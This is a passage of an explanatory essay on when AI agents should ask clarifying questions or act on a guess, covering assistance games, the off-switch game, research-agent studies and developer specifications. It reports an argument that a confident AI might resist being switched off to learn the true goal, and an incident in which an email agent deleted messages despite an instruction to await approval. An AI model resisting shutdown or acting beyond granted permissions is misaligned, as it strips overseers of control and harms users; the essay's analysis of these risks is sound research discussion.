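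De Peuter and Kaski tested a version of this in simulation, on planning a day trip and managing a shop's stock. Their assistant suggested one action at a time, and updated its beliefs after a simulated person accepted or rejected it. It did significantly better than systems that first learned the person's goal and then took over. This supports Shah and colleagues, but the assistant also differed from those systems in leaving the final decision to the person, which may explain some of its advantage. An adviser can make bolder suggestions because the person can reject them, while a system that acts alone has to be careful when it is unsure.

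### The off switch

The best-known result about assistance games concerns an agent that could prevent its principal from stopping it. An agent with a fixed goal has a reason to resist being stopped, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked what changes if the agent is unsure of the goal. Their robot can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off, or announce what it plans to do and let the person decide.

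Suppose an action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot lets the person decide whether to switch it off, and the person always decides correctly, the action goes ahead only when it is good, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. Deferring is therefore worth 4 more than acting at once. This gain is again the value of information, but here the information comes from the person's decision instead of an answer to a question.

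The researchers proved that, in general, a robot never loses by deferring to a person who always decides correctly. It strictly gains if it gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. But the robot has to treat the person's decision as evidence of whether the action is good. If it thought the switch went off at random, deferring would amount to a random choice between acting and doing nothing, which could never beat the better of the two.

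People do make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, deferring is worth

$$0.6 \times 10\,(1-e) \;-\; 0.4 \times 10\,e \;=\; 6 - 10e$$

which is more than 2 only while $e$ is below 0.4. The limit is the robot's own chance of being wrong, and the same holds at higher levels of confidence with these payoffs.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting at once | Deferring to a faultless person | Deferring pays while the person's error rate is below |
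|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

Assuming a fixed error rate is probably too harsh on people, who tend to notice large mistakes more readily than small ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore also used a model in which the person allows an action of value $U$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-U/\beta})$, where a larger $\beta$ means a less reliable person. With $\beta$ at 5, the person gets a decision wrong 45% of the time when 1 point is at stake, but only 12% when 10 points are. In some cases, an agent still should not defer. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

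An agent that keeps deferring might be safe but get very little done. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell (2025), in *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness*, give a mathematical reason to worry less about this. Most guarantees about learning agents assume that the agent can recover from every mistake, which is false when it deletes audit logs. In their setting, an agent can avoid irreparable mistakes by asking for help. They proved that any algorithm that does so also earns a high reward in the long run, with an average shortfall per step that shrinks towards zero.

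### When the agent becomes certain

The table also shows the most serious objection to this view, which is that the robot has less reason to defer as its confidence rises. At 99%, it gains at most 0.1 by letting the person decide, so a small penalty for interrupting them, or a 2% error rate, is enough to make it act alone. This is how it should behave if it is right, since people don't want a helper that still checks everything after ten years, but it is a problem if the robot is certain and wrong.

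Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) call this the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with the example of an AI that has three theories about what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. The AI starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer tries to switch it off. It concludes that blue paperclips were wrong, which leaves red paperclips and yellow staples as equally likely.

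An outcome scores 1 if it completely satisfies whichever theory is true. Making only paperclips or only staples scores 0.5 on average, and so does making half of each. Letting the programmer switch the AI off might score 0.7 by the AI's standard, because people will then pursue what they really want. But the AI would score 1 if it resisted, found out which theory is true and then acted on it. The off-switch game has no such option, because the robot there can learn only by deferring. The game's theorem is correct, but an agent with other ways to learn may have no reason to defer. In the story, people want neither paperclips nor staples, so the AI would end up pursuing a goal that nobody has, even after learning all it could about the two theories.

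Russell disagreed, and the post reports his exchange with Yudkowsky. He argued that specifying how to learn human values is far easier than specifying the values themselves, just as writing a procedure for square roots is easier than working out the root of a trillion-digit number in one's head. Yudkowsky accepted that this was progress towards an agent that gets the goal right, but denied that it was progress towards one that lets people stop it when it has the goal wrong. Russell also maintained that the AI would let itself be switched off, for the reasons in the original paper, because it would begin with weak assumptions about what people want and converge only gradually.

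Which side is right depends on whether $\Theta$, the set of goals the agent considers possible, includes the true goal. If it does, and the agent interprets people correctly, enough evidence leads the agent to the right goal, and it stops deferring when it no longer needs to. If $\Theta$ leaves out the true goal, more evidence makes the agent surer of whichever wrong goal fits best, and it loses its reason to defer when the principal most needs to stop it. Nobody can guarantee that a list of goals is complete. Uncertainty about the goal is therefore a good reason for an agent to ask and accept correction, but a developer who needs the agent to stop on command should also build in that ability separately.

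### Building houses in Minecraft

The Astral Codex Ten post also raised the more practical doubt that nobody knew how to build any of this into AI systems that learn by trial and error. Researchers had solved assistance games only in simple grid worlds with around ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) solved one with about $10^{400}$ possible goals in *AssistanceZero*.

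In their game, a person and an assistant build a house in a world like that of the video game Minecraft. The world is an 11 by 10 by 10 grid, and each position holds one of ten types of block, including air. Only the person sees the blueprint of the house. Both gain a point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose a point for each incorrect one. Some of the work, such as digging the foundation, requires little knowledge of the blueprint, while the decorations require a lot.

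The researchers first tried PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method that adjusts a program's behaviour towards whatever has earned reward. The assistant easily learned to build a house from a known blueprint, but when the blueprint was hidden, it learned to do almost nothing. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong and lost points, so it learned to stop placing them. The reward also depended on what the person did, which made it hard to tell whether the assistant had helped. The researchers then rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks and added an extra signal for correct ones, but it still built only 7% of the house. They also warned that rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks could be dangerous, because it could gain by keeping the person from building.

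AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by searching through possible moves. AlphaZero can search because it is given the rules and the conditions for winning. The assistant isn't given the person's next move or the correct blocks, so it uses a neural network trained to predict both. For every position in the grid, the network gives a probability for each type of block, which amounts to a belief about the blueprint. Before each move, the program simulates many possible continuations, using the network's predictions to supply the person's moves and the reward, and favours moves that turn out well on average. Training then teaches the network to choose such moves directly, and the finished assistant did just as well with the search turned off.

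In tests with a simulated person and unfamiliar houses, the assistant built 27% of the house. The simulated person's building actions fell from 200 to 158, and the pair completed 80% of the house, compared with 71% for the person alone. With a more realistic simulated person, the assistant reduced the person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert, as companies do early in training chatbots, reduced them only to 241.

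In a study with real people, each participant also built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper, in random order. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they gave AssistanceZero 3.1, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They also liked several things about how AssistanceZero handled corrections. For example, if it had built a wall too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

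This is the strongest evidence that the approach can work beyond toy problems, but it covers only watching the person and hedging between possible goals. The assistant could move, place blocks, break them or wait, but it could not ask questions in words. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest extending the method to language models. The assistant's actions would be messages, one language model would play a person with a hidden task, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. They expect an assistant trained this way to learn to ask clarifying questions, because its reward would depend on a task it could not see.

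### The model of the person

An assistance game, like learning from comparisons, depends on a model of how people choose, and an agent with the wrong model will draw the wrong conclusions from good evidence. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of a Minecraft player. Models that assumed players pursue the goal almost perfectly predicted real people poorly and built houses much faster than people do. Models that imitated recordings of real players predicted their moves well, but small errors accumulated and the models finished too little. The best assistants came from models that combined imitation with some planning. These models needed recordings of only 18 sessions with five people, but building a house from a blueprint is a far narrower activity than running a company's server.

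Most models of choice, like Bradley–Terry, allow only for random mistakes. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, point out that this can fail when people are still learning what they want. They study a game in which the person repeatedly chooses among options, discovers from the results which ones are good, and has a robot to help. An early choice may be an experiment, and a robot that reads it as a settled preference will be misled. (Some critics go further and doubt that there is a fixed goal to discover.)

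One remedy is to learn the person's habits of thought along with the goal. De Peuter and Kaski's assistant maintains beliefs about both. It expects the person to choose an action first, then switch to the assistant's suggestion if that looks better to them, which it may not if they misunderstand the problem. The assistant can therefore learn what kind of person it is helping by making a suggestion that different kinds of people would react to differently. In the simulations, the assistant that allowed for these biases did better than one that did not. But De Peuter and Kaski also mention earlier work showing that behaviour alone can't always separate a person's goals from their biases. For example, a principal who never opens the audit logs may simply have forgotten that they exist. Watching for longer won't necessarily show whether this is the reason, so the assistant has good reason to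 ask.

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) avoid much of the problem by not inferring a goal. Their assistant tries to increase the person's ability to control what happens next, which helps with almost any goal the person might have. On the server, such an assistant would favour moving logs to another disk over erasing them, because the principal could still keep or erase them later. The weakness is that an assistant that keeps every option open will not free much space, which is what the principal asked for.

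### Actions as messages

When someone knows that an agent is trying to learn from them, their actions also become messages to the agent, as in the paperclip example. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows how much can depend on whether the agent interprets those actions as messages ("corrigible" means open to correction).

In their example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. Shape A needs both remaining blocks at the side, while Shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The person places the third block and the robot places the fourth.

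Suppose the person wants A, but the robot starts out 80% sure of B. The person puts the third block at the side. A robot that takes this literally assumes that someone who wanted A would have to do this, while someone who wanted B would do it half the time. By Bayes' rule, its belief in A rises from 20% to 33%. Its belief in B is still higher, so it puts its own block on top and completes the wrong shape. If the person had put the third block on top instead, that would have ruled out A. In general, if the robot's initial belief in A is below one third, the person cannot get A built, however rationally they act.

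Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot assumes that the person is choosing actions with the robot's reaction in mind. Someone who wanted B could have made that obvious by placing a block on top, without losing anything. Since they didn't, the robot concludes that they want A, whatever it believed before. The researchers proved that a single round of this reasoning gives the best possible play whenever each goal has a distinctive action and the person loses nothing by choosing it. The reasoning also takes little computation, which is unusual for assistance games.

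The result is less reassuring if the person isn't thinking about the robot. Someone who wants B and places the third block without much thought will put it at the side half the time, and the robot will then build A. If there is an 80% chance that the person wants B, the robot that treats the placement as a message builds the right shape 60% of the time with such a person, while the literal robot does so 80% of the time. With a person who does choose the placement as a message, the figures are 100% and 80%. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that their robot at least responds to people, so people can learn to steer it. That argument is persuasive for a robot that someone uses every day, but less so for an agent that a stranger uses once. An agent that can speak can solve the problem more easily by asking "A or B?".

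A person and an agent may also have to develop their signals as they go. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a game with many rounds in which the goal can change each time. The person sees the goal and acts, the agent sees only the action and responds, and both then see the reward. Learning is difficult because there are so many possible arrangements. With ten goals, and five actions each for the person and the agent, there are about 30 billion ways to combine a rule for how the person signals each goal with a rule for how the agent responds to each signal.

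The researchers give the first efficient learning methods for this game with a proven guarantee. Over $T$ rounds, the pair scores at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best fixed arrangement would have scored, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$. Leaving aside constants, the shortfall averages 0.1 points per round after 10,000 rounds and 0.03 after a million, where a perfect round scores 1. If the two share a codebook from the start, the shortfall grows only as $\sqrt{T}$. The researchers also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a larger fraction than 63%, unless a widely held belief in computer science is false.

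The guarantee has a large gap for agents that work with people, because it requires the person to follow a learning algorithm too, and real people will not. It also assumes that the goals don't change in response to what the agent does, and the researchers show that learning has fundamental limits when the goals do change this way.

### Conversations as a hidden-task problem

*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of model to language-model agents. The hidden state contains the task the user has in mind and how much of it the user has worked out or revealed so far. The agent sees only the conversation. At each turn it writes a message and either continues the conversation or commits to starting the task. The paper uses the model to measure agents, but the agents don't plan with it.

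The researchers took tasks from shopping, professional work and coding, and had a language model play a user who began with a vague request such as "I need something to keep him busy". After each turn, the agent ranked 15 candidate tasks, including the real one, in a separate conversation. The agent succeeded if it ranked the real task first when it committed. Across 14 models, the average success rate was 22% for shopping, 28% for professional work and 32% for coding, compared with about 7% for random picks. All 14 models were about equally good at the shopping tasks when they had the full details, so the difficulty was finding out what the user wanted.

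GPT-5.4 usually committed to an answer within about two turns, while the small open model Qwen3.5-9B took six to nine. Longer conversations did not guarantee better results, and on shopping tasks both models were right less than a sixth of the time.

Fifty people then took the agent's role for five shopping items, with a simulated user who began with a more concrete request. They found the right product 48% of the time, compared with 37% for the best model and about 25% for the median one. When the researchers gave the models the people's conversations, the median model's success rate rose to 49.5%. So, in the language of assistance games, the models were reasonably good at updating a belief about what the user wanted, but poor at choosing actions that would improve it.

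Training Qwen3.5-9B with a reward for ranking the real task highly and a small penalty for each turn helped somewhat. On vague shopping requests, the model's success rate rose from 15% to 24%. The share of cases in which it was confident and wrong fell from 53% to 19%, mostly because it became unsure in those cases. This is an improvement for an agent that can still ask or hold back.

These figures probably understate what models can do, because the researchers set the models to reason as little as possible and developers have since released stronger ones. Simulated users were a fair substitute for real ones in one check, where agents found the right product 42% of the time with simulated users and 41% with real ones. But the real users in that check already knew what they wanted, so the vaguest requests remain untested with people.

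### Several principals

An assistance game has one person, and its good properties depend on that person having no reason to mislead the agent. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, consider an agent that works for several people who want different things. The agent tries to do what is best for the group, but each person wants what is best for themselves.

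Suppose an agent sets an office thermostat to the average of the temperatures two people say they want. One wants 20 degrees and the other wants 24, so if both answer honestly, the agent sets it to 22. But if the first person says 16, the average is 20, which is the temperature that person wanted. The agent now has a false belief about that person's preference. Observing behavior instead of asking wouldn't prevent this, because the first person could turn the dial to 16 whenever the agent is watching.

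Fickinger and colleagues show that a theorem about voting, proved by Allan Gibbard in 1973, applies to an agent that learns from several people's demonstrations. If the agent follows a fixed rule with no element of chance, and people care much more about what it does later than about the demonstrations they give it, then only two kinds of rule give each person a best strategy whatever the others do: rules that allow only two outcomes, and rules that let one person decide. The researchers also wrote a program that searches for misleading demonstrations. In a small grid world, a person did best by being honest when the other person's tastes were similar to theirs, and by misleading the agent when they were not.

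Their partial remedy for lying is to let people operate the system themselves while the agent learns, so that each person has to live with what they choose. If the first office worker had to sit at 16 degrees for a week before the agent took over, they would be less tempted to exaggerate. Answering a question falsely in a chat window has no such consequence, so here watching people can be more trustworthy than asking them.

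A company can also decide in advance whose answer counts. Suppose the administrator wants to free the disk space and the legal department wants to keep the audit logs. A rule that the legal department decides is a dictatorship in the theorem's sense, and it gives the legal department no reason to lie.

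## The case for acting on a good guess and asking rarely

People usually hand a task to an agent so that they can stop thinking about it. Each question uses some of the attention they hoped to save, and an agent that asks ten questions about a ten-minute job saves them little. Supporters of asking rarely expect a capable agent to guess most of the missing details correctly, and they expect people to find it easier to correct the remaining mistakes than to answer questions.

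Context often makes clear what a request means. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, mentions users who paste in an error message and write nothing else. They probably want an explanation. If they paste in code along with failing tests, they probably want a fix. In either case, the agent would learn almost nothing by asking.

A draft can also prompt the person to supply details that the request left out. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* reports on three junior researchers who spent two weeks using a deep research agent, a program that searches in many steps and writes a long report with citations. When an answer disappointed them, they rewrote the question, and in 176 of 203 cases the final question contained information missing from the first. They may have known some of it from the start, but they wrote it down only after seeing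 an answer that lacked it.

Asking too often can also make the answers to important questions less useful. OpenAI warns that users who have to confirm trivial actions may get into the habit of confirming everything. When the principal says "yes" automatically, the agent learns nothing about what they want.

### Mixed-initiative software

In the 1990s, researchers disagreed about whether to build agents that act for the user or better tools for users to operate themselves. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz argued for combining the two and set out twelve principles for software in which either the user or the program can take the initiative. Under several of these principles, the program should estimate how likely it is that the user has a particular goal, and weigh how much a needless question would bother the user before asking it. Users should be able to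 dismiss a wrong guess easily. When the user's goal is uncertain, the program should do less but do it correctly, and let the user finish.

Horvitz's example was LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's email and calendar program, Outlook. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated from the text how likely the user was to want the calendar. It had learned to do this from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. If it couldn't identify a day and time, it showed the relevant week. Even a wrong guess left the user close to the right place in the calendar.

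LookOut also adjusted the timing of its offers to the length of the message. Horvitz had measured how long people spent on a message before they turned to the calendar, and found that they took longer with longer messages, up to a point. If the user ignored a question, LookOut removed it after a while.

### When to act and when to ask

Horvitz compared the expected value of acting, asking and doing nothing. The same reasoning supports asking when the answer is worth the trouble of asking. People who accept this reasoning can still disagree about how often an agent should ask, because they estimate the expected values differently.

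Suppose the agent's best guess is wrong with probability $p$. Acting on a correct guess gains $g$ and acting on a wrong one loses $l$. A question costs $c$ and always gets a correct answer, after which the agent does the right thing. Acting at once is then worth

$$(1-p)\,g - p\,l \;=\; g - p\,(g+l)$$

on average, while asking is worth $g - c$. The agent should therefore act without asking when

$$p < \frac{c}{g+l}$$

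The sum $g+l$ appears because a mistake causes a loss and also forfeits the gain from acting correctly. If a correct action gains 10, a mistake loses 60 and asking a question loses 2, the limit is 2/70, or about 3%, so the agent needs to be 97% confident. If a mistake causes no loss beyond the forfeited gain, the limit is 2/10 and 80% confidence is enough. The table shows the confidence an agent needs for other values, with the gain still at 10.

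| Loss from a mistake | Question costs 0.5 | Question costs 2 | Question costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 80% | 50% |
| 10 | 97.5% | 90% | 75% |
| 60 | 99.3% | 97.1% | 92.9% |
| 600 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

The case for asking rarely is strong in the top right of the table, where mistakes are harmless and interruptions are very disruptive. It is weak at the bottom, where even a disruptive question is worth asking unless the agent is almost certain of its guess. These figures don't help an agent that hasn't noticed that the request leaves something out.

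A program like LookOut, which offers help that nobody has requested, can also stay silent. Suppose silence scores 0, opening the calendar scores +10 if the user wants it and −10 if not, and asking first subtracts 2 points. LookOut should then stay silent if the chance that the user wants the calendar is below 20%, ask if it is between 20% and 80%, and act if it is higher. If asking subtracted more than 5 points, it would never be the best choice, and LookOut should switch straight from silence to action at 50%.

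These limits depend on the situation. As Horvitz points out, an unwanted window does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the program needs more confidence before it opens one. If the user is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, so the program should act on weaker evidence. LookOut came with default values for each outcome, but users could change them or set the two limits themselves, which is one practical way for an agent to learn what a person's time is worth.

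### Mistakes that the principal can correct

The formula treats every mistake as permanent, but the argument for drafts is that many are not. Suppose the principal notices a mistake and has the agent put it right, at a total cost of $r$. The mistake then costs $r$ instead of $g+l$, and the agent should act without asking when

$$p < \frac{c}{r}$$

If a correction takes twice as much effort as a question, the agent needs to be only 50% confident in its guess to act without asking. If a correction takes no more effort than a question, the agent should never ask.

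This is the best argument for acting first, but it depends heavily on the principal noticing mistakes. If the principal misses one mistake in ten and each missed mistake loses the full 70 points, the average loss per mistake rises from 4 points to 10.6, and the confidence the agent needs before acting rises from 50% to 81%.

An agent can also choose an action that does little harm if it is wrong. In the logs example, deleting everything required 97% confidence. Sparing the audit logs when the principal wanted them deleted only lowers the score from 10 to 6. Asking a question lowers the score by 2, so the agent can spare the logs without asking if it is more than 50% sure that the principal wants them kept.

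### Stating an assumption and carrying on

An agent can also state its assumptions and keep working. In the server example, it might report that it treated logs older than 90 days as old and left the audit logs alone. The principal can read that in a few seconds and is more likely to notice a mistake.

Stating an assumption helps more when the agent does it before an irreversible step and leaves time for an objection, because the principal can still prevent a mistake instead of only learning about it afterwards. The statement also has to be easy to find, and the principal is more likely to miss it deep in a long report.

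An agent can check several assumptions with one question. In an example from OpenAI, a user asks an assistant to plan and book a business trip to London. The assistant replies with a list that includes non-stop flights, three nights near Canary Wharf and a limit of $4,000, and asks whether to go ahead. The user only has to respond to the items that are wrong.

### What happened when research agents guessed

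*How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, a study from October 2026, measured how often deep research agents ask, state an assumption or do neither. The study first examined what people leave out of their questions. In the 176 pairs of questions from the three junior researchers, the first version lacked a limit on scope, such as a period or a place, in 45% of pairs. It lacked a precise technical term in 37% and a preference about the answer in 33%.

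They then took questions from three existing test sets and had a language model remove one or all of these kinds of information. Two of the researchers checked the results. The team also tested the procedure by running it on the junior researchers' final questions and asking another model to distinguish the rewritten questions from the junior researchers' own first versions. That model was right 58% of the time in one run and 54% in another, only slightly better than chance.

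The agents DR Tulu, Tongyi DeepResearch and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with search tools each answered both the complete and the stripped questions. The first two are fairly small models trained for this work. The agents' instructions didn't mention that a question might be incomplete. A language model graded every answer by how well it met the needs expressed in the complete question. The table gives the results for questions with all three kinds of information removed.

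| Test set | Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Showed no awareness | Change in answer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA | DR Tulu | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% | −62.8% |
| ResearchQA | GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% | −64.8% |
| ResearchQA | Tongyi | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% | −60.2% |
| ScholarQA-Bench | DR Tulu | 1.0% | 12.9% | 86.1% | −35.5% |
| ScholarQA-Bench | GPT-5.4 | 12.9% | 13.9% | 73.1% | −25.8% |
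| ScholarQA-Bench | Tongyi | 0.5% | 15.5% | 84.0% | −52.8% |
| DeepResearch Bench | DR Tulu | 1.0% | 51.0% | 48.0% | −43.6% |
| DeepResearch Bench | GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 32.6% | 54.7% | −45.4% |
| DeepResearch Bench | Tongyi | 2.0% | 18.0% | 80.0% | −40.0% |

The agents rarely asked, and their guesses were often wrong. Scores fell less when only one kind of information was missing than when everything was. On ResearchQA, for example, DR Tulu's average score fell from 0.79 to 0.62 without the scope, to 0.57 without the technical terms, and to 0.29 when everything was missing. Removing preferences usually lowered scores less, and the difference could often have been due to chance.

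The wrong answers were also hard to recognise, because the agents' citations supported their claims about as often as before. One question was about inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, after a tonsil operation. When the question didn't mention the operation, DR Tulu wrote mainly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score halved. A reader who knew the subject would have spotted this quickly, but others might have had to finish the report, work out what was missing and run another search. For them, correcting a draft may be no easier than answering a question.

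Guessing sometimes worked. When the researchers removed "moderate-to-severe" from a question about treating eczema with the drug methotrexate, the answer still covered those cases and kept its perfect score. But the agents' searches generally suggest they were filling gaps with what they had learned in training. When a question was missing its scope or several details, more of their search terms came from neither the question nor the documents they had found.

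In three of the four conditions, agents that stated an assumption lost more quality than agents that showed no awareness of a gap, but this doesn't mean that stating assumptions makes answers worse. As the researchers point out, agents may notice mainly the gaps that are hardest to fill, and guess the easy ones correctly without comment. The grading also left out the main benefit of stating an assumption, which is that the reader can correct it. The study didn't measure how much better the answers would have been if the agents had asked and someone had replied.

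### What developers tell their models

Developers' published instructions mostly favour guessing in conversation but being careful when the model takes actions. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to assume that users want what an average, reasonable person would want, and to avoid trivial questions. If the intent is unclear, the model should give an answer that works under several readings or make a safe guess, stating assumptions and asking questions as appropriate. When acting as an agent, it should minimise any irreversible harm from a misunderstanding.

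An agent should sometimes ask before taking a consequential step. The user may have made a mistake, such as leaving out the word "not", or an instruction may conflict with what the user seems to want. An instruction may also come from text the user didn't write, such as a web page they pasted in without reading carefully.

OpenAI added its main rules for agents in September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The rules compare an agent to a consultant with an agreed scope of work, which sets out what it may do, how much it may spend and when it must stop and ask. The scope should settle the most important uncertainties at the start, so the agent can leave the user alone afterwards.

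OpenAI revised the Model Spec again on October 29, 2026. According to the company's summary, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, the revision changes the guidance on side effects and introduces a structure built around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice. He also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so fail to teach a model what to do in hard cases. That matters for deciding when to ask, because a model needs the least guidance in obvious cases.

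In Claude's constitution, Anthropic says that it generally prefers cultivating good values and judgement to setting strict rules and decision procedures, and that it tries to explain the rules it does set. It wants Claude to understand most situations well enough to work out the rules for itself. By that reasoning, Claude should understand why interruptions are annoying and why deleting files is serious, and weigh the two case by case when deciding whether to ask a question.

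OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues for writing more down. A model rarely knows a user's full situation, so even an intelligent one has to make many judgement calls, and published defaults make the results easier to predict. A principal who knows that an agent always asks before deleting can safely stop watching it. But nobody can write a rule for every case, and the two companies may be moving closer together. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement where their instructions don't cover the situation.

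### People whom the average leaves out

If an agent assumes that everyone wants what most people want, its mistakes fall on people with unusual preferences. Someone who is unusual in many ways may get a wrong guess on almost every task, while most users never see a problem. The formula for when to ask doesn't account for this. If 10% of users differ from the rest on some detail, an agent that needs 80% confidence to act without asking will guess, and it will guess wrong for the same 10% every time.

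*When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) uses a simplified mathematical model to work out how much an AI system should ask before it produces anything. Its measure of success combines how well the result represents a user's preferences with the burden that questions place on users who want a quick answer. The system can ask about a preference or infer it from what it knows about people in general. Because preferences are often correlated, one answer can also help it infer others. The paper shows that asking can reduce the systematic bias that comes from inference.

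Correlation between needs matters because one question can then settle several decisions. Suppose an agent books trips for 100 people, ten of whom use a wheelchair and need a suitable room, taxi, seat and restaurant. A traveller loses 10 points for each wrong booking and 2 for each question. If the agent guesses that nobody needs any of this, the ten travellers lose 400 points in total. If it asks everyone one question, the 100 travellers lose only 200 points in total and all four bookings are settled, so the agent should ask.

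Now suppose that the four needs are unrelated and a different ten people have each one. Guessing still loses 400 points, but asking loses 800, because the agent would have to ask everyone four questions. By this count, it should guess. An agent that gave extra weight to people who would otherwise get a bad result might still ask.

Supporters of acting first can reply that an agent doesn't have to treat each user as average for long. Horvitz's principles include remembering recent exchanges and continuing to learn from what the user does. An agent that asks about wheelchair access once and remembers the answer doesn't need to ask again for later trips. It also helps if the agent states its assumptions, although the people it misunderstands still have to correct it.

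This reply is convincing for an assistant that someone uses every day, but less so for a new user or a one-off task. An agent that remembers personal details also raises privacy concerns. The objection is still a reason for an agent to ask early about details on which people are known to differ, especially if one answer would settle several of them, but it doesn't require the agent to ask about everything.

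### Actions that nobody can undo

Supporters of acting first make an exception for steps that nobody can undo, such as deleting the audit logs. The formula supports this exception, since an agent needs 99.7% confidence to act without asking when a wrong guess means a loss of 600 and a question means a loss of 2.

OpenAI illustrates the exception with a user who asks an assistant to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete six months of old promotional emails. Although the user has explicitly asked for deletion, OpenAI recommends that the assistant still offer to show the list of newsletters first and to archive the emails instead. The assistant may be fairly sure what the user wants, but a mistake would be hard to reverse.

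In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described an accident with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. Yue had told the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to wait for approval before doing anything. It started deleting emails anyway. Yue couldn't stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer. By Yue's account, the inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its record of the conversation, and in doing so it lost the instruction to wait.

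Yue had told the agent exactly when to ask, and the agent lost that instruction. The accident is therefore not a case of an agent that should have asked about an unclear request, though people sometimes treat it as one. Neither a better guess about Yue's wishes nor a better rule for deciding when to ask would have solved the problem. The accident does count against relying on correction, because Yue noticed the mistake at once and still couldn't stop it in time.

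A more reliable safeguard is to put the limit outside the conversation. OpenAI proposes that agents record their agreed scope in a structured form that lists which tools they may use, how much they may spend and when they must stop. The software around the model can then enforce those limits. If it blocks the delete command until the principal approves it, the block still works after the model has lost the instruction. Developers have to choose carefully which commands to block, though, because a principal who has just clicked through fifty approvals may not read the next one.

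## The case that questions shape their own answers

Agents that ask when the answer is worth the trouble of asking, and agents that plan under uncertainty, both treat the principal's intent as something that exists before they ask about it. An answer may be slightly off, as a thermometer reading may be, but it measures something that was already there. Many psychologists who study choice think that people often form their preferences while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind, so a different question would have produced a different preference.

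*The Construction of Preference*, Slovic's 1995 review of this research, begins with a story about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic argues that preferences are often like the third umpire's pitches. When an agent applies Bayes' rule, it can allow for a wording that is known to push people towards yes. But if the person had no preference before the question, the agent has no existing preference to correct the answer towards.

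### Preference reversals

The best-known evidence comes from an experiment on gambling. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) gave 173 students pairs of imaginary bets. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The two bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would sell each one for.

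Someone who prefers the safer bet should ask more for it. But 127 of the students, or 73%, later put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safer bet. Carelessness can't explain this, because careless mistakes would go in both directions. In 42.5% of all cases, students chose the safer bet and priced the long shot higher, while in only 3.1% they chose the long shot and priced the safer bet higher. Nor were they indifferent, since they reported equally strong preferences whether or not they later reversed them.

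Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, usually by too little. When people choose between two bets, they have no such starting point, so they give more weight to the odds.

Slovic describes how the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out in 1979 to discredit this result with an experiment that addressed thirteen possible objections, but still found the reversals. Other economists eventually eliminated the reversals in markets where people made the same decisions repeatedly, saw the results and faced harsh penalties for inconsistency. A principal answering an agent's question usually has no such repetition, feedback or penalties.

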